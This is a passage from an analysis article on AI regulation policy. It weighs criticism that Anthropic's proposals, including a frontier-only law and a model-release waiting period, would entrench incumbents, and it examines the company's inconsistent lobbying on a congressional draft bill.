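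David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticized Amodei's second essay on similar grounds, arguing that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then use them to keep competitors out. He also objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would be able to shut it off.

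Fixed costs do favour large companies. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 10% for one with $500 million. To address this, Amodei proposes applying the law only to developers at or near the frontier. That would exempt nearly all start-ups, but not a new company trying to reach the frontier, which is the kind an incumbent has most reason to fear.

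The objection that these rules would protect incumbents is stronger against the testing and auditing requirements than against the speed limit, which might have the opposite effect. If the law used the same trigger as Anthropic's own rule, the speed limit's waiting period would apply only to models that advance the frontier. The leader would have to wait before using its new model, while a laggard could use its own immediately and catch up. An incumbent that wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to choose this rule.

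Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. A regulator with the power to block models could use it for political reasons, or spare a company the president liked. Court review would reduce that danger but slow the regulator down.

### Is any of it enough?

The voluntary steps are small compared with the problem the companies describe. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects Anthropic's 14-day rule to gain only weeks, but he thinks the safety work needs many years.

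Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that only a law can ensure everyone complies. He defends Anthropic's measures as first steps toward such a law. Even if they gain very little time, they could serve that purpose by showing whether a company can follow a waiting period without losing its place in the race.

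His company has been less consistent in Washington. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting to Congress. Under that draft, according to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the full text became public, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise the part about state laws.

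In the November essay, Amodei instead argued that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm they cause. Those positions would allow much more restraint than the October draft did, but the essay named no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit.
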